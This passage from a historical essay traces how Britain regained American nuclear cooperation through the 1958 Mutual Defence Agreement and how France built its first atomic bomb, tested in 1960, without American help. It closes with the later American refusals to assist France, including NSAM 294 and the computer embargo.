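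| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | About 3 megatons | Most of its force came from fusion; the largest British test |

After the third test, Cook told the operation's commander, "We haven't got it right." He added that they would have to do it all again as soon as possible, before a ban came into force.

Officials publicly described the first test as a successful hydrogen explosion, and they did not reveal until the end of the Cold War that the second bomb was really an atomic one. In 1992, after the government had released some of the documents, Norman Dombey and Eric Grove called the affair Britain's "thermonuclear bluff". The charge is fair for the second test but too strong for the other two, which were genuine attempts at a hydrogen bomb that performed badly. The American observers, whose opinion mattered most, had the instruments and experience to judge the results for themselves, so the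 bluff probably didn't fool them.

The failures made some ministers wonder whether Britain needed a true hydrogen bomb. Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, pointed out that the large atomic bomb met most military requirements and that the tests were very expensive. Cook answered that such a bomb used too much costly fissile material, could not exceed about a megaton, and could not be made small enough for missiles or for aircraft smaller than the RAF's largest bombers. Sandys was not convinced, but he and Harold Macmillan, prime minister since January 1957, authorised more tests.

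Cook's team simplified the design and gave it a more powerful atomic trigger. To save time and money, the RAF dropped the next bomb off Christmas Island itself, only 20 nautical miles from an airfield where about 3,000 men lived. It exploded with nearly twice the force the scientists had predicted, and damaged buildings, fuel tanks and helicopters. The result of Grapple Y was close to what the designers had calculated, which showed that they understood the design better. In a last series in August and September 1958, Aldermaston worked on smaller and lighter triggers. Britain then joined the United States and the Soviet Union in suspending tests.

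Britain tested a successful hydrogen bomb five years after the United States. The main reason for the gap was that Britain started later, because it was still building atomic bombs. American secrecy explains only part of it. Aldermaston took a little over three years from the Cabinet's decision, while the Americans took a little under three from Truman's announcement in 1950, with far greater resources and several years of earlier research.

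### Sputnik and the American promise

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked many Americans, who had assumed that their technology kept them ahead and safe. Lewis Strauss, who had opposed sharing with Britain in 1949 and now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, visited Macmillan on 9 October. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Macmillan wrote the next day to Eisenhower and to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state. He urged Eisenhower to pool the two countries' resources, which would require changing the law.

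That same day a reactor at Windscale caught fire. Macmillan worried that the accident would make British scientists look incompetent and give opponents of cooperation an argument. He had the extra copies of the report on the fire destroyed, along with the printers' type.

Macmillan flew to Washington later in the month and found the Americans badly shaken. On 25 October he and Eisenhower issued a joint statement, the *Declaration of Common Purpose by the President and the Prime Minister* (American Presidency Project, 1957), which called national self-sufficiency outdated. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act to let scientists and engineers from Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries" work closely together. The two leaders set up one study group on missiles and another on nuclear cooperation, under Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's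 Atomic Energy Authority. Strauss came to support sharing, partly because he got on well with Plowden. Macmillan told the House of Commons about Eisenhower's promise (Hansard, 1957).

Sputnik and Eisenhower's long-standing dislike of the McMahon Act explain his promise better than the British hydrogen bomb does, though accounts often credit the bomb with restoring the partnership. He made the promise two weeks before Grapple X, when all Britain had to show was a large atomic bomb and two weak hydrogen devices. The hydrogen bomb mattered more in the following months, when the administration had to persuade Congress.

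On 24 October Eisenhower told Macmillan privately that about four weapons applications were too secret to share until the Americans were satisfied that the Soviets knew about them. He thought the Soviets already knew about two. The remark suggests that American officials were now prepared to give an ally what the Soviets already had, whereas the assumption in 1946 was that sharing with anyone was dangerous.

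### The condition of substantial progress

Eisenhower met congressional leaders on 3 December and asked for more freedom to cooperate with all America's NATO allies, not just Britain. At Joint Committee hearings in late January 1958, members questioned defence officials sharply about the spread of nuclear weapons and objected to a plan to pay Britain $30 a gram for plutonium that cost $12 a gram to make. Senator Clinton Anderson opposed the whole proposal but attracted little support. Carl Durham, the committee's chairman, backed the president.

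Concerns about British security had done much to stop earlier proposals but hardly affected this one. Nobody had shown that Britain was much better at catching spies than it had been in 1951. But the Soviet Union now seemed to be ahead in some fields, and Britain had a hydrogen bomb. The committee's earlier objections were therefore probably as much about usefulness as about spies, since members accepted the risk once they could see some benefit from cooperation.

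The committee narrowed the proposal. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958) allowed the president to transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons to another nation, provided that nation "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The same condition applied to nuclear material for weapons. A companion clause, still in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the sections after it, sets the same condition for sharing weapons data and also requires that the data be necessary to improve the other nation's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons.

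The United States could now help an ally improve its bombs but not get its first one. Only Britain qualified, which excluded France, among others. In early June, according to a State Department record, Dulles told Macmillan that the committee's amendments were satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted".

The condition was sensible because giving weapon designs to a country without the bomb would create another nuclear power, the outcome the committee's members had been asking about. Britain already had the bomb, so helping it make a better one did not add to the number of nuclear powers. An experienced partner would also have something to give in return.

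But Britain needed American information most between 1946 and 1952, when it would have needed fewer engineers and less money with it, and the condition would have barred Britain from receiving it throughout that period. An ally had to build its own reactors, separation plants and bombs before it could ask for the knowledge that would have made them cheaper. Other allies could also see from the rule that they had to succeed without American help before they could get it. Dulles had worried that special treatment for Britain would complicate relations with other allies. Critics later argued that the arrangement encouraged countries to acquire nuclear weapons, though historians have found this hard to prove or disprove.

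Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and Dulles signed the treaty with Britain the next day. Eisenhower (1958) then submitted the treaty to both houses of Congress, and it took effect on 4 August as the Mutual Defence Agreement. The preamble to the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) states that both countries have made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, the finding the new law required.

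Under the treaty, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", each country would give the other classified information on atomic weapons when it judged that the other needed the information to improve its weapons. The United States would sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years. Neither country would give the other atomic weapons themselves. Neither could pass what it received to a third country without permission, unless the other party had already given that country the same information. The clauses on exchanging information would last at least ten years, after which either government could end them at set intervals with a year's notice.

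### What each side learned

The first meeting took place in Washington at the end of August. The Americans described nine of their weapons, and the British described seven designs, including some that they were about to test. In *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, Vance (1958) wrote that some of the British information matched what the Americans had given, but that the British "went further" and explained the general state of their weapons work.

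Macmillan was delighted. He wrote to Plowden that the Americans were amazed by how much Britain already knew, and that this had persuaded them to share more than they had intended. In his diary he noted that the Americans had expected the exchange to be "all give".

The Commission's reports to the Joint Committee partly support him. In them, the Commission described British weapons research as advanced in both atomic and hydrogen bombs, and expected some of it to benefit the United States. One British technique was new to American designers and interested them a great deal. In another area the British knew as much as the Americans had in 1956, or slightly more. But in the most important field, two-stage hydrogen devices, the Commission put Britain at the American level of about 1954 or 1955, three or four years behind. It did not want to adopt any British weapon as a whole.

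The Commission also noticed that the British had done little to prevent a nuclear explosion if a bomb's ordinary explosives went off by accident. The McMahon Act had withheld this safety knowledge along with other weapons information, although doing so had no clear benefit for American security. However, British safety experts later refused to approve an American warhead as it stood, and Aldermaston had to adapt it to British safety rules.

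At a second meeting, in Albuquerque in mid-September, the Americans handed over blueprints and specifications for several warheads. Two Los Alamos scientists watched a British test at Christmas Island that month, and the Americans invited British observers to their own tests in October. John Corner, who led Aldermaston's theoretical physicists, estimated that the exchanges gave British scientists two years' worth of knowledge.

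Britain adapted an American warhead for its Yellow Sun bomb, and each new bomb cost £500,000 instead of the £1.2 million it cost with a British warhead. The British warhead needed much more fissile material to do the same job. The navy put an American reactor in its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1960. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain exchanged about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. Much of the uranium became submarine fuel. From 1962 Britain also tested its weapons underground in Nevada.

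### The charge of dependence

Britain had struggled to build its own weapons, but it soon relied on the United States for much of what it needed. It bought American Polaris missiles in 1963 and later Trident missiles, and fitted them with warheads made in Britain. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the spending on developing and producing the Trident warhead was in the United States. A 1974 CIA assessment noted that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology had come from the United States, so Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission.

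Critics could point to consequences of this dependence. American presidents approved no new categories of information for exchange between 1965 and about 1971, and the talks between weapons scientists dwindled. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush halted nuclear testing in Nevada, which also ended British testing.

Without American technology, Britain would probably have had a smaller and more expensive force, because it could not afford to develop a full range of weapons alone. Its dependence on that technology did not settle who would decide to fire the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, American officials correctly believed that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union on its own if Washington failed to help. Attlee had given much the same reason for starting the bomb programme in 1947. Both governments evidently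 still found the arrangement worth having, since they renewed it repeatedly and extended it indefinitely in November 2024.

Britain would have been even more dependent on the United States if it had accepted the American offer of 1949. By 1958 it had several hundred people who could judge what the Americans offered, and it had something to offer in return. The years of exclusion left it in a better position in the exchange than it would have had at the start.

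### What the twelve years cost

Twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the Mutual Defence Agreement. Secrecy probably delayed Britain's atomic bomb by one to two years. The lack of American help delayed its hydrogen bomb by perhaps another year or two, based on Corner's estimate of what the exchanges were worth. These periods overlap with delays that had other causes, such as the late decision to build a hydrogen bomb.

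The financial cost is easier to see in particular cases than in total. American data would very likely have spared Britain the three disappointing tests of 1957 and the interim weapons based on the large atomic bomb, which used a great deal of enriched uranium. The two Yellow Sun bombs differed in cost by £700,000, which shows how much a single imported design could save on each weapon.

The United States lost less than Britain from the break in cooperation. It went without British ideas that its designers later found useful, but the Commission's reports suggest that these were improvements to particular parts rather than whole weapons. The break also helped the United States by keeping its hydrogen bomb work from Fuchs during his last years of spying, and from Maclean.

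The McMahon Act caused more awkward problems for the military. American bombers had operated from British bases since 1949, and the two air forces expected to fight the same war. Yet American officials needed a new law in 1954 and an agreement in 1955 before they could properly tell the RAF the size and weight of the bombs it might have to carry.

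## France: the bomb tested in 1960

Five French scientists who worked at the Montreal laboratory during the war were France's main link to the Allied atomic project. Two of them, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had worked in Paris with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize winner whose team was trying to start a chain reaction in uranium. In May 1939 the team filed three patents, one of them on explosives. As France collapsed in June 1940, the armaments minister, Raoul Dautry, sent Halban and Kowarski to England with 26 cans of heavy water, the world's entire stock according to the French atomic energy commission's own history (CEA, 2025). The physicist Pierre Auger and the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt joined the Montreal work through Free France, the movement Charles de Gaulle led from exile. Joliot-Curie stayed in Paris and joined the Resistance.

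### What the French learned in Canada

Halban was the laboratory's first director. Kowarski refused to work under him and stayed in Cambridge until 1944. He then moved to Canada and led the work on a small heavy-water reactor, which started up at Chalk River in September 1945.

Goldschmidt was the only French citizen to work on the Manhattan Project inside the United States. In 1942 he spent a few months in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg's group, which was working out how to separate plutonium, and he continued that work at Montreal. Britain's process at Windscale also came out of the Montreal laboratory, so Britain and France began with much the same plutonium chemistry.

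The French scientists had no part in the work at Los Alamos and no access to Hanford. When the Combined Policy Committee approved the Chalk River reactor in Canada in April 1944, General Groves demanded the removal of Halban and every other scientist without British nationality, according to the Nuclear Museum. John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director, but nobody enforced the rest of the demand strictly. Kowarski arrived that year, and Goldschmidt stayed until 1946.

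The French came out of the war knowing much less than the British. They had not learned how a plutonium bomb worked and, like the British, had not learned how to make plutonium in quantity. But they could build a research reactor and separate tiny amounts of plutonium, the first things a new programme would have to do.

### American attempts to contain the knowledge

Joliot-Curie was a communist, and the Americans expected the returning scientists to report to him. A speaker in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* recalls the suspicion that they would "spill the beans" as soon as they got home and that Joliot-Curie would pass everything on to Moscow. Unknown to Groves, Klaus Fuchs was already sending Moscow far better information from Los Alamos, so a leak through Paris would probably have added little.

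Guéron, Auger and Goldschmidt told de Gaulle about the American project in a back room in Ottawa on 11 July 1944, more than a year before Hiroshima. Auger went home after the liberation of Paris that August, against American advice. The British let Auger go because they had to work with de Gaulle, who might otherwise demand a share of the secrets or move closer to the Russians. In November Halban visited Joliot-Curie in Paris with British approval, which infuriated Groves. In his memoirs, in a passage reprinted by the blog Isegoria (2025), Groves complained that France had gained "a bargaining power out of all proportion" to what its early patents deserved.

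Groves had the scientists watched and their conversations in London recorded, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017). Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt eventually reached an agreement with Washington that let them work for the French programme but tell it only about work they had done themselves in Canada. The restriction probably did little to hold the programme back, because they had worked on what France needed first and knew little about the rest.

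The Americans did better at keeping people and uranium out of French hands. In April 1945 an Allied team seized Werner Heisenberg, other leading German physicists and an experimental reactor in a part of Germany that French forces were about to control. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, writes that the Americans wanted the physicists for American intelligence work and wanted to keep their knowledge from France. The British and American deal for the Congo's uranium ore ended an arrangement Joliot-Curie's team had made with the mining company in 1939. France still had about eight tonnes of uranium oxide from that arrangement, which it had hidden from the Germans, much of it in Morocco.

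Richelson's documents include six reports on French atomic work that the Manhattan Project's intelligence section collected in 1946. One contained a rumour that French scientists were willing to sell their knowledge of atomic explosives to a smaller country. That summer Goldschmidt watched the American bomb tests at Bikini as an official French observer.

### The commission, the first reactor and the first plutonium

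De Gaulle's government created the CEA on 18 October 1945, nine months before Congress passed the McMahon Act. The founding order charged it with developing atomic energy for science, industry and national defence. The CEA takes this as proof that its founders already had military uses firmly in mind. Even if they did, they were in no hurry. De Gaulle said that month that "we have time" for the atomic bomb. Dautry, who ran the CEA jointly with Joliot-Curie and also oversaw the country's rebuilding, liked to say that he was the minister of reconstruction, not of destruction.

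Joliot-Curie ran the scientific side. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* describes him as a consistent opponent of atomic weapons, but according to another account he promised de Gaulle in 1945, "I'll make you a bomb, General, your bomb." If he said it, he soon changed his mind. In June 1946 the French ambassador told the United Nations that France's aims were entirely peaceful. This policy matched Joliot-Curie's view and suited French governments that had no means of making a bomb.

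The first French reactor, Zoé, started up in an old fort at Châtillon, outside Paris, on 15 December 1948. It ran on uranium oxide and heavy water and produced only a few kilowatts. Kowarski had built a similar reactor in Canada three years earlier. Also in 1948, prospectors found a rich uranium ore at La Crouzille in central France, so the programme could eventually do without uranium from the Congo. In November 1949 Goldschmidt's team isolated a few milligrams of plutonium from Zoé's used fuel, in a laboratory at a former gunpowder works.

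France had therefore gone from nothing to producing its own plutonium in about four years, without American help. Its first reactor had started only sixteen months after Britain's. But Britain was already building two production reactors at Windscale, and France had not planned any.

The Cold War made Joliot-Curie's position untenable. He said publicly that his staff would refuse if the government asked them for an atomic bomb, and he promoted the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons that the French Communist Party supported. The government dismissed him on 28 April 1950. Francis Perrin, a physicist from the pre-war Paris team, succeeded him in 1951. Pierre Guillaumat, who had run the government's oil policy, replaced Dautry the same year.

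Joliot-Curie's dismissal made little visible difference to American cooperation, which suggests that his politics had not been the main obstacle. The McMahon Act barred sharing atomic information with any foreign country, and French communism still worried American officials after he left. In 1951, State Department intelligence wrote a profile of Perrin that covered his political history as well as his career.

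### The 1952 plan and Marcoule

In the summer of 1952, parliament passed a five-year plan that was officially about energy but eventually gave France enough plutonium for a bomb. Félix Gaillard, a young politician whom Goldschmidt had been briefing on atomic questions since 1949, drew up the plan. It provided two graphite reactors and 38 billion francs, about £39 million at the official exchange rate. This was slightly less than Britain had spent on its nuclear weapons facilities by March 1953.

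France chose plutonium for much the same reason as Britain. Its engineers thought a uranium enrichment plant was out of reach at the time (Académie de l'air et de l'espace, 2020). Some of the CEA's scientists wanted to stay with heavy-water reactors, but making enough heavy water would have been too expensive. Graphite reactors could run on unenriched French uranium.

The plan did not commit France to a bomb. The CEA describes these years as a "common trunk", meaning that civil and military programmes would have needed the same reactors and plutonium. But members of parliament understood that plutonium could be used in bombs. The Communists proposed an amendment to prohibit France from making atomic weapons, and a large majority rejected it. Even Jules Moch, a Socialist who opposed such weapons, voted against the amendment because he thought France should not give them up alone. Gaillard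 said it would be odd for France to refuse on principle to do what countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain were doing.

The first reactor, G1, started up at Marcoule on the Rhône on 7 January 1956. It was a prototype that used more electricity than it generated, and it could make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Like the Windscale reactors, it used air for cooling. Two much larger reactors, G2 and G3, started up in 1958 and 1959, and a plutonium separation plant at Marcoule began operating in 1958.

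### When France decided to build the bomb

Several events in 1954 pushed French leaders towards an atomic weapon. In the spring, Vietnamese forces surrounded a French army at Dien Bien Phu, and France asked the United States to use atomic bombs to save it. The United States did not, and the army surrendered. In August the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a proposed joint European army whose treaty would have stopped members from running independent atomic weapons programmes. NATO was also planning to rely on atomic weapons early in any war with the Soviet Union, which left France with little say over its own defence. In September the French chiefs of staff endorsed a national atomic weapon within NATO.

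Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France signed secret decrees in October and November 1954 creating committees on military uses of atomic energy. On 26 December he met ministers, officers and scientists to discuss whether to go ahead. They seem to have agreed to start a secret weapons programme and a nuclear submarine programme, and to put a formal decision to the cabinet. His government fell in early February 1955, before the cabinet considered it.

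Two days after the meeting, however, the CEA created a weapons office with a deliberately dull name, the Bureau of General Studies. Colonel Albert Buchalet took charge of it in March 1955, with oral orders to build a bomb. In May the armed forces and the CEA signed a secret agreement on the work, and the government raised the CEA's five-year budget from about 40 billion francs to 100 billion. Successive prime ministers let the work continue but said little about it in public.

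Mendès France later denied that he had started the bomb programme. He said in the 1970s that the meeting had only kept the option open, partly to press the Americans and Russians to stop testing. By then many of his supporters were pacifists, so he had a reason to play down his part. But his version has some support, because there was no cabinet decision.

The Suez crisis removed much of the remaining doubt. In November 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union threatened them with rockets, the United States pressed them to stop, and they withdrew. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, had offered assurances that France would give up the bomb if countries reached an early disarmament agreement. After Suez he sped up the weapons programme. At the end of November the ministries of finance and defence agreed that the CEA should also build an enrichment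 plant.

On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, now prime minister, ordered preparations for a test in the first quarter of 1960. His government fell within days, and the Fourth Republic, France's political system since 1946, collapsed soon afterwards. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the order. On 5 July he told Dulles, "One thing is certain: we will have atomic weapons." Three days earlier, Eisenhower had signed the amendment that opened American weapons secrets to Britain but not to France.

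Historians and officials have dated France's decision to build the bomb anywhere from 1954 to 1958, depending on what they count as a decision. The CEA dates the political choice to 1954. A CIA study, *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964), gives the same year but attributes the decision to the discovery of large uranium deposits. This explanation is weak, since the best-known discovery came six years earlier, while the political shocks came in 1954 itself. Richelson writes that France had made no decision by the mid-1950s and moved towards one after Mollet's government fell in 1957. His account fits what American intelligence could see, but not Buchalet's orders or the budget increase of 1955.

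Dominique Mongin and Marcel Duval, who wrote some of the main French studies, stressed continuity from one government to the next. Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, agrees that interest in the bomb started long before de Gaulle's return, and argues that the decision became clearer after Suez. The most convincing account may be that France decided in stages. It approved plutonium production in 1952, set up a weapons team in 1954 and 1955, and fixed a test date in 1958. Until 1958 a determined prime minister could have stopped short of a test.

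The argument may be hard to settle. Vaïsse (2011), in *L'historiographie française relative au nucléaire*, notes that General Jean Crépin revealed new details of the December 1954 meeting only at a conference thirty years later. He also warns that a 2008 law, which closes any archive that could help someone make nuclear weapons, has badly damaged the prospects for further research.

### What the Americans and British withheld

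The United States withheld enriched uranium from France for most of this period. By 1955 it had refused for years to share its knowledge of how to enrich uranium or to trade uranium-235 for French plutonium, according to Deschamps in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*. The uranium-235 it did agree to supply came in small amounts at a very high price and, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, was too weakly enriched for military use.

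In July 1955 France proposed a joint enrichment plant to the five countries with which it was negotiating Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The plant would cost around 50 billion francs, more than the entire 1952 plan, and take five to seven years to build. France's partners were interested at first. Then the Americans, who had loosened the McMahon Act's controls in 1954, offered to sell uranium-235 at less than half the price the European plant would have to charge. In February 1956 Eisenhower offered 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for research reactors and power stations. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian minister who led the talks, conceded a month later that the offer made the plant less important. By May 1957 France was the only one of the six that still wanted to start building immediately.

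Deschamps writes that Eisenhower was determined to talk the Europeans out of the plant. Cheap fuel worked better than secrecy because it gave France's partners what they wanted from the plant, under American monitoring, and left France to pay for its military ambitions alone. The partners also had doubts about the cost and about a shared factory whose output could go into French bombs, so they might have refused anyway.

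France built its enrichment plant alone at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley, starting in 1960. Working alone delayed its use of enriched uranium in weapons by years but had little effect on the date of the first bomb, which used plutonium. The Americans became a little more generous with nuclear help that did not involve weapons. In May 1959, according to the State Department, they agreed to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor.

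Britain might also have helped France, since it could enrich uranium by 1954 and knew how to build plutonium plants. But it was trying to regain American cooperation and had good reason not to upset Washington. In July 1955 a member of parliament asked the government to open talks with France on atomic information for defence, like those it had held with the United States. A minister replied that a NATO agreement already covered this and that there was no need for talks (Hansard, 1955).

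France then asked the American and British governments for technical help. In Bermuda in March 1957, Dulles and Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, discussed the request and ways to hinder or advance the French programme, according to the Wilson Center's summary of *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Selwyn Lloyd* (1957). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that the United States and Britain agreed that year not to share information from their nuclear programmes with France or West Germany. American restrictions on France therefore covered British knowledge too, including what British engineers had worked out themselves because the Americans would not tell them.

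### What France could read

Much of what the McMahon Act had protected became public during the 1950s. The Smyth Report had already described the main routes to fissile material in 1945. After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, the United States gradually lifted its restrictions on reactors that used enriched uranium. In August 1955 the United Nations held a large conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, where scientists from several countries described reactor and chemistry work that their governments had kept secret.

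France both gave and received information on plutonium separation at the Geneva conference. Goldschmidt and two colleagues presented a paper on separating plutonium with solvents, drawing on what the CEA had learned since 1949. By then France had been producing small amounts of plutonium for nearly six years. The conference came too late to shape G1, which was five months from starting up. It probably helped more with the later reactors and the separation plant, because French engineers could compare their designs with those of countries that had run similar plants for years.

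In minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which the legal advocacy group ICAAD has put online, Willard Libby defended the decision to declassify the principle of gaseous diffusion. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, doubted that it was wise, because he thought the Russians had probably used the information to develop their own process. In fact, they had held stolen reports on diffusion since 1943. France's experience is better evidence of how much the declassified principle helped other countries. The principle had been public for years, but France, like the Soviet Union and Britain, had to master the machinery for itself, and it did not produce its first enriched uranium until January 1964.

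It is less clear how much published information helped the bomb's designers. Theatrum Belli's *13 février 1960, la France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires* attributes the French bomb's greater power, compared with the Nagasaki bomb it resembled, partly to knowledge gained since 1945, including published data and observation of American measurements. French scientists could draw on fifteen years of open physics, and they knew, as Manhattan Project scientists had not, that this kind of bomb worked. But governments kept the details of weapon design secret throughout the 1950s, and Buchalet's team had to do its own experiments with explosives.

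### The test of 13 February 1960

American intelligence followed the project closely. The Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)* reports that in 1959 the CIA estimated France would have 15 to 25 kilograms of plutonium for military use by July and might test a bomb as early as November. The estimate was far more accurate than the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb, although France's reactors were much easier to observe and its leaders had largely announced their plans.

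The test, code-named Gerboise Bleue after a desert rodent, took place on a steel tower near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, at 7:04 a.m. on 13 February 1960. The explosion yielded about 70 kilotons, although one French scientist put it at 60. Britain's first bomb had yielded 25. De Gaulle, who had waited fifteen years for a French bomb, declared, "Hooray for France!"

People in Africa suffered much of the harm from the test, which France carried out in Algeria while the country was still under French rule and fighting for its independence. The French government had earlier considered a site in Corsica but dropped it after protests on the island. The test contaminated a stretch of desert about 150 kilometres long, and the French Senate later accepted that some areas nearby had received a significant dose of radiation. Ghana froze French assets within days, and Morocco withdrew its ambassador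 from Paris.

### Why it took until 1960

The French test came more than seven years after the British one. The dates of the main steps show where most of the gap came from.

| Step | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research reactor | December 1946 | August 1947 | December 1948 |
| Government commits to large-scale plutonium production | August 1945 | December 1945 | July 1952 |
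| First production reactor | June 1948 | October 1950 | January 1956 |
| First test | August 1949 | October 1952 | February 1960 |

France approved its plutonium programme six and a half years after Britain, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between their first tests. France took about seven and a half years from approval to test, and Britain just under seven. France built its first production reactor, G1, faster than Britain built its first, though G1 was smaller than the Windscale reactors.

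The comparison slightly favors France because it started later, when more information was public. It also obscures how slow the French program was at the end. France took four years from the start of its first production reactor to its first bomb test, compared with two for Britain. G1 made little plutonium, and the separation plant did not open until 1958. The weapons team was new and had trouble getting help from the army's atomic section, which had existed since 1951. The section's engineers joined the CEA's team only in 1958, under pressure from de Gaulle, and then supplied an important component of the first bomb. Better cooperation between the CEA and the army might have saved more time than American advice on the same subject.

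A shortage of money held France back badly before 1952, when the country was rebuilding after occupation and fighting an expensive war in Indochina. But Britain was also close to bankruptcy when it decided to build a bomb in 1947, and the French government more than doubled the CEA's budget in 1955 once ministers wanted a weapon. Lack of money probably explains why France couldn't have matched Britain in the late 1940s, but not why it waited until 1954 to set up a weapons team.

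French politics explains more of the delay. The CEA's scientific head for its first four years opposed the bomb. Governments of the Fourth Republic rarely lasted a year, and several prime ministers preferred to keep the option of a bomb open without deciding whether to build one. Putting off the decision suited a country that depended on American aid and, after 1949, on NATO for its defence. Attlee had worried in 1947 that the United States might leave Europe to defend itself. French leaders had less reason to fear this until Dien Bien Phu and Suez showed them that the alliance would not protect all of their interests.

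American secrecy probably delayed the French bomb by no more than one or two of the thirteen years between the McMahon Act and the test. Hanford's records would have helped the designers of G1 and of the separation plant, and weapons data would have saved Buchalet's team many experiments. The ore monopoly may also have slowed the first years, before France's own mines were producing. This estimate is less certain than the one for Britain, because a French government of 1948 might not have used American help to build a bomb, especially with Joliot-Curie in charge of the atomic program.

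Exclusion from American nuclear cooperation also pushed France toward the bomb. Vaïsse concluded in a 1992 article that competition among allies did more than any enemy threat to make France choose the bomb. Britain's 1952 test threatened France's standing in Europe, and the Anglo-American partnership left French leaders feeling that France was a second-class ally. If the United States had treated France as it treated Britain, they might have felt less need to prove themselves. They would probably still have wanted a bomb, since Britain had wanted one even when it expected full American cooperation. But the American refusals gave supporters of the French bomb a good argument, and events in 1954 and 1956 made that argument much more persuasive.

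## France after 1960: continued refusal, then secret help

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, eighteen months after the Mutual Defence Agreement opened American weapons secrets to Britain, but the test did not lead to a similar treaty for France. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who joined the French weapons office in 1954 and later wrote an account of the hydrogen bomb programme, recalls only one piece of American help in those years. Early in 1958 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, let a secret French mission visit the Nevada test site to learn how to analyse a nuclear explosion, but the visitors learned nothing there about bomb design.

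The 1959 agreement on enriched uranium gave France fuel for a prototype submarine reactor. According to the record of a U.S. congressional hearing, the Kennedy administration sent Congress another agreement with France in 1961, as part of a NATO plan to equip members' forces with weapons that could deliver nuclear warheads. So the United States would help France fuel a submarine reactor and prepare to fight alongside American forces, but it would not help France build its own bombs or missiles.

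### Why Kennedy and Johnson refused

By testing a bomb in 1960, France went some way towards meeting the condition Congress had set in 1958, that a partner must have made substantial progress by itself. After that, the American refusal to help France depended less on the law's wording and more on what presidents wanted.

Kennedy and Johnson opposed any French nuclear force. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that both administrations feared the spread of nuclear weapons would make the United States more likely to be drawn into a nuclear war. According to Space Daily, American leaders were particularly worried that events would lead the two German states to seek nuclear weapons. An American intelligence estimate from about 1963, published by The Black Vault, listed eight countries besides France that could afford a nuclear force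 within ten years, though the analysts believed that only China had started a weapons programme.

On 20 April 1964 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the policy in writing. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) told agencies not to assist French nuclear warheads or the missiles and aircraft to deliver them. The ban covered information, equipment, joint research and dealings between private companies, "either directly or through third parties", that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French force. Agencies also had to avoid anything that would mark the United States as a major supplier.

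The memorandum made an exception for countries that assigned their nuclear forces to NATO and used them independently only when supreme national interests were at stake. Britain had accepted terms like these when it arranged to buy Polaris missiles in December 1962. De Gaulle wanted a force under French command, so the exception was useless to him.

It is hard to tell whether the refusal discouraged other countries. West Germany did not build a bomb, but it had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, and it relied on American troops for its defence. The United States had also weakened its argument by helping Britain. A German politician who wanted a bomb could have pointed out that Britain had received American help after building one and that France was managing without it.

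Secretary of State Dean Rusk read the memorandum as confirming existing policy, not as a general embargo. In late 1964, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he told Bundy this and said that agencies should take equal care not to refuse France things that would not help its nuclear force. France had been waiting since June for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under the 1959 agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission thought the amount would matter little to the French programme. Rusk urged approval, arguing that the French would see a refusal as a broken promise and a hint that they no longer contributed to the common defence.

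### The computer embargo

Computers were a harder case because they were commercial products with many uses, and the government could block a sale only through export controls, which require official permission before goods, software or technical data go to foreigners. In the same letter, Rusk discussed two computers that American companies wanted to sell to France. He was unsure whether blocking the sales would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade, and he put off making a recommendation.

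The US government later settled on refusing computer sales. Henry Fowler, the Treasury secretary, explained the position in an exchange of letters with Michel Debré, the French finance minister from 1966 to 1968. Fowler cited American policy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose members had promised not to encourage anyone else's nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France had not signed the treaty and was still testing there. But when two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reviewed the matter in 1975, they saw little basis in the treaty for banning the sales. They wrote in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the real basis was Bundy's memorandum.

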